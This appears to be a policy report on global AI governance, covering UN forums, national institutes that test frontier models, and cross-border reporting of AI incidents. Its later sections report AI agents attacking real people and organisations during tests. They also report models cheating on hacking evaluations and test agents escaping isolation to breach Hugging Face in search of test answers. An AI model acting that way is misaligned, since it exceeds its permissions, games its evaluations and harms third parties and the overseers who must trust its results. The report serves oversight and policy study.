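The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's directory of domain names. It can enforce its decisions without a treaty because companies that run or sell domain names sign contracts with it, and a company that breaks its contract can lose the right to do so. Representatives of those companies, network operators and internet users choose most of the board. Governments only advise the board, which can reject even their unanimous advice with 60 per cent of its votes.

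A dispute over the ending ".amazon" tested this arrangement. In 2013 Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon basin, persuaded the governments' committee to object to an application for it from the retailer Amazon. ICANN's board rejected the application, but an independent review panel found in Amazon's favour in 2017, and in 2019 the board let the application proceed despite protests from the region. ICANN gets most of its income from fees paid by the companies it oversees.

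ICANN has power because everyone with a website needs to be in the same directory. AI has no such directory, so a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to be listed before releasing a model. At a workshop in Geneva in July 2026, described in the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, participants asked whether a similar body could exist for AI. The closest equivalent to ICANN's directory is perhaps a register of AI agents. If websites started refusing agents without a verified identity, whoever ran the register could set conditions for being listed.

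### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance resembles the IGF much more than the ILO or ICANN. It meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share experience. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first session.

Preparation took six months and gave non-state groups a larger role than the meeting itself did. The co-chairs held consultations online and in different regions, and invited stakeholders as well as states to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. They also circulated a questionnaire asking respondents to choose up to four priorities from the Assembly's seven topics and to suggest how the Dialogue should work. They received more than 1,500 submissions, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens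 with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, by the count on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and that over 1,000 organisations from outside government took part. The organisers had grouped the seven topics into four themes:

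- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, cultural and technical effects
- gaps between countries in skills, access and infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how to make national approaches compatible
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

The timetable favoured governments. In the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, ministers and other senior officials had three and a half hours of plenary time for statements. Other participants had one hour, plus a share of the closing session. The thematic discussions ran two at a time, so a country or charity that could afford to send only one person missed half of them. Participants had to represent an organisation, and those from outside government needed accreditation.

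Civil society groups had already objected, in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), that an early draft of the resolution gave them no structured role and referred only to "relevant stakeholders". The final resolution used the same phrase. After the meeting, five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that they had few chances to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. At the Geneva workshop, some participants called the consultations "more monologue than dialogue". López accepted that voices were missing and partly blamed language barriers.

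The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so no government had to agree to it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging. First, AI has great promise if people weigh its risks, and countries need the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment. Third, human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone.

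Few governments would object to any of the four areas of convergence, which limits the value of the agreement. The four areas contain no bans or legal duties, though the civil society coalitions had asked for both, including bans on mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, and compulsory assessments of AI's effects on human rights and the environment.

### Capacity or safety

Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The most likely explanation is that most governments represent countries with little AI industry, where officials worry at least as much about being left out as about harm from frontier models. Many of the companies and researchers who replied already have the skills and computing power that those governments want.

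The split is less clear than it looks, because the respondents chose themselves and a single organisation's form may have counted as much as a government's. They also meant different things by safety. CCIA (2026), an American lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, chose both safety and capacity-building among its four priorities. It valued safety because users who trust AI will buy more of it. Counting CCIA and the civil society coalitions together under "safety" hides their main disagreement, because CCIA wanted voluntary standards while the coalitions wanted compulsory checks before companies deploy AI.

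Capacity and safety also overlap, because a regulator that cannot test a model or investigate a complaint needs training before it can protect anyone. Funding data centres and cheaper access to AI does much less for safety, and may spread AI faster than officials learn to supervise it. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always good for poor countries. It would therefore be more useful for the next session to discuss which kinds of capacity to fund.

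Respondents asked for the process to continue after July in more than 500 submissions, up to a third of the total.

### What the Dialogue cannot do

The Dialogue cannot make rules, demand documents from a company or check whether a government has kept a promise. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so another forum for describing them adds little.

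They also found that speakers seldom named those responsible for harm and rarely mentioned warfare or domestic surveillance. The mandate excludes military AI but not surveillance. However, governments that monitor their own citizens have little reason to raise the subject in a forum where they have most of the speaking time.

The second session takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors as co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because their consultations with governments are supposed to end in agreed "common understandings", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

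A common understanding is not a treaty or even a resolution, and the Assembly did not define it. Because governments have to agree on the text, it will probably be as general as the Geneva summary, but it would carry more weight, since a diplomat could later hold a government to words it had accepted. Binding rules are a remote prospect. The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, called them essentially unachievable in the present political climate, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

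Governments may also decide the Dialogue's future at the Compact review, since the resolution names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a July discussion run by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, noted that the Scientific Panel has a three-year term, while only one more session of the Dialogue is guaranteed (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

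### The AI for Good Global Commission

In the same week, the ITU took a different approach to consultation by putting company executives and political leaders on one body. It launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, and the members first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, co-chair it. Kagame's website puts the number of commissioners at 44. They include Estonia's president and policymakers from countries such as Singapore and Namibia, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). Tanner and colleagues list Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the industry members.

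The commissioners cannot make rules. They meet once a year and issue calls to action on trust in AI, access to it and its use against global problems. Their work on trust will cover "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible development, so the chief executives among them will help advise on how much governments should regulate their companies.

The model is the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Over the next 15 years, the share of the world's people who were offline fell from about 70 per cent to a quarter. Stokel-Walker treats the Commission's record as a warning because so many people are still offline, which is a little unfair given that decline. But phone companies and governments paid for most of the new networks, and nobody knows how many they would have built without the Commission's encouragement.

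Civil society and academia have no seats on the AI commission, and neither do the American and Chinese governments. The *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) from ECNL, a European legal group, objected to this. More than 45 organisations and individuals signed it, and most of the organisations were from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They asked for seats and an explanation of how the commission's work would fit with the Dialogue's.

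An earlier version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page stated that the commission brought together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. The commission later removed "civil society" from that sentence and announced on the page that new commissioners would join to widen the range of views. The new wording is more accurate, but it leaves open whether any of the new seats will go to the groups that complained.

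### Whether companies should help to decide

One argument for including companies is that developers have the training records, the results of internal tests and the logs that show how people use a model. The Scientific Panel had to rely on a developer's own account for some of its evidence. CCIA argued that people who build and sell AI can tell officials which rules would work, and asked for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments".

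The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is good evidence for this argument. Governments made all the decisions, but engineers from the industries concerned advised them through the treaty's technical panels and helped to identify substitutes. Their help allowed governments to phase out the chemicals faster than they had planned.

Critics fear that companies will use their place in consultations to weaken oversight of themselves. CCIA's submission gives this fear some support. The group asked for equal footing but wanted the Dialogue to avoid "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes", and it opposed laws that force companies to disclose source code or pay for training data. Some of those objections may be sound. But an equal say would help companies block decisions they dislike, and a forum without power could not enforce any decisions they failed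 to block.

Tobacco is the strongest precedent for keeping an industry out of policymaking. In 2000 an inquiry for the World Health Organization (WHO) found that cigarette companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programmes, partly through consultants who hid their links to the industry. The tobacco treaty of 2003 therefore requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. By contrast, most governments want more AI and need developers' help to understand it. Hidden interests are still a concern, which a public register of who pays each adviser would partly address.

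There is less evidence of corporate influence over AI meetings, and most of it concerns who gets attention. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes an earlier summit where industry set much of the tone, while a panel that raised questions about power was given the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now told Stokel-Walker that the AI for Good summit had been a week of hearing what industry means by "good". These accounts show that companies dominated the discussion, but not that a government changed a rule as a result.

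Shared bodies can also blur responsibility. If a minister's AI policy fails, voters can remove the minister and a court may be able to review the decision. If presidents and chief executives issue a joint call to action and nothing follows, each can blame the others and nobody has broken a law. Adding civil society would not solve this, because campaigners do not answer to voters either, but it would bring in different evidence. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the open letter, said that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI.

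Companies' knowledge justifies questioning them but does little to justify giving them a vote. Governments that host frontier developers can require test results by law without offering anything in return. Other countries depend on what companies and host governments choose to share, so they gain the most from a forum that companies attend but have the least power to set its terms.

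## Testing of AI models by national institutes

Governments can get their own evidence about a frontier model by testing it, which the UN's Scientific Panel has no right to do. National AI institutes do most of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years.

### How a government tests a model

Testing ideally starts before the public can use a model. The developer typically gives the institute's staff a private connection to the model on company servers, so no copy leaves the company.

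In a capability test, the staff give the model tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network or planning a laboratory experiment. To find out the most the model could do, they often ask the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting dangerous help. In a safeguard test, they leave these protections on and try to get round them. Governments need both results because a model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable to release if its safeguards are strong, but a thief who copied the model could remove them.

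Institutes have also begun to check whether models stay within their instructions. In September 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

After testing a model, an institute tells the developer what it found and often publishes a summary. National law determines whether anyone can act on the findings against the developer's wishes.

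### Legal powers behind the tests

| | Main testing body | How it gets access | What the government can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Advise the developer and warn the public |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreement with the developer | Put pressure on the developer or use export controls |
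| European Union | AI Office | Legal right, for models on the EU market | Order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, impose fines |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Compulsory registration of public services | Refuse registration or suspend the service |

The British institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. Developers presumably cooperate because they get specialist testing and want to avoid a law that would force them to cooperate.

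In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it does not mention testing and that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but its parent agency has only a consultative role under the order. In September, a coalition of policy groups asked the President to publish the detailed framework, which was confidential (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,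 2026).

Voluntary testing may not be fully optional for American developers. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic's competitors therefore have a good reason to agree to testing.

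On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the voluntary accord includes independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

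The companies will choose the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed a separate proposal for an industry-funded testing body and compared it to credit rating, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

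The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much clearer powers under the AI Act of 2024. It can demand documents from the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market. If the documents do not show whether the developer is following the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need its approval to release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale while officials gather evidence.

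Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. An official standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Officials also run their own tests. The tests focus much more on the content of a model's answers than on abilities such as hacking, and the rules do not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

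### What the British test of two OpenAI models established

On 1 December 2026 the British AI Security Institute published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a well-protected company network without human help. In April it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

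The institute then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The report describes the results as a rapid advance since April.

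The test also let outsiders check the developer's judgement. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level. It gives that rating to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported the rating for both models.

The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the developer's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result also does not show the upper limit of the model's ability, because the model beat the simulation every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

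The timing shows how little power the institute has. Its staff had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, ending on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public report came out roughly two weeks after the launch, when people in other countries could already use the model.

### The international network of institutes

The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. That November, they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with counterparts elsewhere. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

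After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the network's work more accurately, since its members mainly compare methods. The network has no power to demand access to a model or make its members use a particular test.

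The first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in late 2024, showed how easily laboratories can get different results from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, a freely available model from Meta, the same set of school mathematics problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, Britain at 94.8 and America at 96.4. The teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to limits on answer length and differences in how their software read the answers. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

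The same teams gave the model a reading test in which some questions had no answer. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. All three scores were correct, but the British team measured how the model did with basic instructions, while the American result was closer to its best performance. A government worried about hacking needs to know the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will also spend time getting the most out of it.

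In February 2025 the members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Five months later they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages (AI Security Institute, *International joint testing exercise*). The teams used two AI models to mark the agents' behaviour and compared the marks with those of human reviewers. The AI markers disagreed with the humans in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although it remains a member.

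Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests in the July 2025 exercise. Faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' ability. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. However, the British institute reported in 2026 that giving agents more compute did change their measured ability, so settings that suit one year's models may be too restrictive for the next year's.

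The institutes got their mathematics scores to agree by meeting every week and sharing code. A foreign government that received only the final percentages would not have known which score to believe. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, covering how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep records.

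### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. A company selling a pesticide in several countries might have to repeat the same safety tests in each, spending more money and using more laboratory animals. Governments also had good reason to distrust laboratories, because American officials had discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing contractor, had faked results.

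In 1981 the OECD's member governments agreed on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under this system, a government must accept a safety test from another participating country if the laboratory followed two sets of OECD rules. The Test Guidelines describe how to do each test, such as measuring whether a substance poisons fish. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and reports its studies.

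Suppose an Indian laboratory tests a pesticide on fish for a company that wants to sell it in Japan. If the laboratory followed both sets of rules, the Japanese regulator cannot demand that the test be repeated just because it was done abroad. The regulator can still ban the pesticide, since the agreement covers the data and leaves the decision to each government.

Each country inspects its own laboratories, and under OECD rules, evaluators visit every national inspection programme every ten years. The system opened to countries outside the OECD in 1997, and the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) counted seven of them as full participants. The OECD names them as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

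The OECD estimates that the system saves €309 million a year. This is its estimate of its own programme, but countries with no obligation to join have done so, which is some evidence that the benefits are real.

### What the same system would need for AI

A shared system for AI would first need common methods. Chemical guidelines can stay in use for years because a substance does not become more toxic as laboratories get better at testing it. AI tests go out of date much faster, as Zero Energy did on its first use. A model may also have seen the questions in training. Governments would therefore do better to agree on procedures than on a fixed list of questions. A common procedure could require testers to report the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how much compute it could use and how uncertain the score is. The network's guidance is an early step towards such a procedure.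 A new version of the model, or a change in its safeguards, might need a new test.

Inspectors would also have to check the laboratories' testing and containment. They could rerun a sample of tests and read the records for signs that a model had cheated. The British institute found such signs in all its hacking evaluations. In 2026, during a routine hacking test at the same institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this and later tightened its security. If one of the most experienced testers can lose control of an experiment, a new institute should not handle dangerous models without an outside check.

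Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to copying the system used for chemicals. A chemical regulator can read the full study, but a full record of an AI test may reveal a company's technology, instructions for an attack or test questions that future models could be trained on. The Canadian institute has proposed that testers publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or ways to get around safeguards. Foreign governments would then have to accept some conclusions without seeing all the evidence, so they would need more confidence in the inspections than chemical regulators do. One solution might be to let a few security-cleared inspectors from other countries read the full record at the institute that made it.

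Companies would also need a reason to take part. Chemical companies save money under the OECD system because many governments require safety data before a product goes on sale. Few governments require outside tests of frontier models, so mutual acceptance would spare AI companies few repeated tests. It would become more useful if more countries made testing compulsory, and it would be easier to set up before their testing methods diverged.

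### Whether the UN should have a testing body

On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A UN body could help develop those methods and pass results to governments that cannot produce their own. The network's members represent only 35 of the UN's 193 states, even counting all 27 EU countries. The other 158 can read the British institute's public reports, but they have no say in which risks or languages it tests.

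Security is the strongest objection to letting a UN body test unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that even an American body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A UN body that recruited from rival states would worry developers and their governments more. The United States voted against the Scientific Panel's membership even though the Panel only reads published research, so it would be very unlikely to give UN staff access to secret models.

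Speed is a smaller problem. Nearly 200 governments could not agree on a new method in the four days the British institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra, or even in the 30 days under the American order. But a UN body would not need their agreement on each test if the General Assembly gave it the same freedom as the Scientific Panel has.

The Council on Foreign Relations described people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource, and said that they increasingly work for private companies. A UN laboratory would compete with the national institutes for these few people, and might weaken the institutes.

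These objections are much weaker for models that anyone can download. A UN body could test those without a company's permission or access to its secrets. In July 2026 the British institute found that the best downloadable models had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments would get results later than from tests done before release, but would still learn what attackers can already use. The UN could also pay universities to test models in languages that the institutes have not covered, work that would need local speakers more than security clearances.

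Common testing methods will be of limited use if the United States and China each follow their own. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. China is outside the institutes' network, but both countries belong to the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which already works on ways of comparing AI systems. A participant in the Brookings discussion saw coordinating existing institutions as the UN's most plausible role. In testing, the UN could start by asking Chinese and Western laboratories to run the same harmless test on the same downloadable model and compare their records, as Britain, Singapore and the United States did in 2024.

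## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Testing can miss a fault that appears only when people use a model. A test can also go wrong, as happened at the British institute when its agents acted against real people and organisations. The developer or tester usually knows about the problem first, so governments elsewhere often need a warning before they can act.

### The parts of a reporting system

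The reports officials receive depend mostly on how the law defines an incident. If a law covers only deaths and large losses, officials will get few reports, and each will come too late for the victims. If it covers every odd answer from a chatbot, they will struggle to find the serious cases. Officials can learn the same lessons from near misses, with less harm done, but a company can easily hide a near miss because nobody outside has noticed it.

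A law on incident reporting must name who has to report. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), mandatory duties typically fall on businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish. The deadline depends on how many days the law allows and which event they are counted from. For example, a deadline fifteen days after the first alert can fall earlier than one three days after a company's lawyers agree that an incident took place.

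Some authority has to receive the incident reports, work out which ones matter abroad and decide how much to pass on. People also need protection if they are to report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems for the aviation regulator, which waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reported the event within ten days.

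Three older regimes, for disease, nuclear accidents and air crashes, have combined these parts across borders. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) refers to all three.

### Disease outbreaks and the record in Covid-19

Governments rewrote the WHO's International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had been slow to disclose the SARS outbreak. A warning goes through five steps:

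1. Each state keeps a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.
2. National officials assess an urgent event within 48 hours. They ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade.
3. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the focal point must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.
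4. The WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial sources. It asks the state to confirm them, and the state owes a first reply within 24 hours.
5. The WHO's Director-General takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

The fourth step mattered most in the Covid-19 outbreak. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the rules allowed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before a research team published the sequence on 11 January.

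The WHO's Director-General declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that he could have done so on 22 January. Faster notification would have helped, but the panel also found that many governments waited to see what would happen even after this warning, and it called February 2020 a lost month.

The regulations also do little to protect a country that reports promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. An AI company or government that reported an incident might reasonably expect similar treatment, such as a ban on the company's model in countries where nothing had gone wrong.

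### Early warning of nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force that October.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. The IAEA passes the information to other members. Governments can choose whether to report accidents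 outside this definition, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

This system is weak because each government judges its own accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that reactors produce. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russian officials denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have been required to notify anyone even if the scientists were right.

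After a nuclear accident, instruments in other countries can detect the fallout. An AI agent that escapes from a test leaves traces only in the logs of the developer and of whoever it attacks, so other governments would depend more on those two parties to report what happened.

### Aviation investigations that do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out how countries report and investigate aircraft crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes must quickly notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, as well as the operator's country. It must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, unless the aircraft is small. It then leads an investigation, and each of the other countries can send a representative who may examine the wreckage and see the evidence. A preliminary report is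 due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within twelve months.

The investigation's "sole objective" is to prevent further accidents, so investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can still pursue the airline, but they must do so separately. Pilots will probably say less if they expect their statements to end up in court, so states must also restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless a national authority decides that disclosure matters more.

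Investigators can nevertheless criticise a company's management, because poor training or a rushed schedule may cause the next crash too.

Flying has become much safer since governments adopted the annex in 1951, though better aircraft, navigation and training also contributed. The rules work badly when the country leading the investigation has something to hide. In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran denied it for three days. Iran then led the investigation, as the annex provides, and ICAO could not take it over. Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's final report as inadequate.

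### What AI developers must report today

AI developers face several national and regional duties but no global one.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
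| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market regulator |
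| OECD | News coverage of harm or potential harm | None | The public |

California's definition of an AI incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from a stolen model or from loss of control, and catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

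Little of this information can reach other countries. The text that the California Legislature adopted lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments or the UN. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests and that companies can redact trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualify.

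New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as similar frameworks inspired by California's. New York's 72-hour limit is therefore a smaller improvement than it looks, because it doesn't apply to anything that the definition of an incident leaves out.

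In the EU, a voluntary code of practice clarifies what it means to report an incident "without undue delay". Companies have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's terms provide that a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing a report.

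The OECD imposes no legal duty to report AI incidents. Its taxonomy distinguishes AI incidents, in which a system contributed to harm, from AI hazards, in which it plausibly could have, with further categories for serious incidents and disasters. In 2025 it added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an event, such as the kind of system and the people it affected. The OECD's monitor collects cases from news coverage. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) said that it was trying to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, so the OECD's vocabulary may still become common.

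### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. Around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

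The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* is the source for Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
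| Late May | Staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and resumed testing | OpenAI's security team |
| From 10 July | Agents used Hugging Face accounts and then broke into its servers | Hugging Face, once it detected them |
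| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | Law enforcement and the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | OpenAI, which then told Hugging Face |
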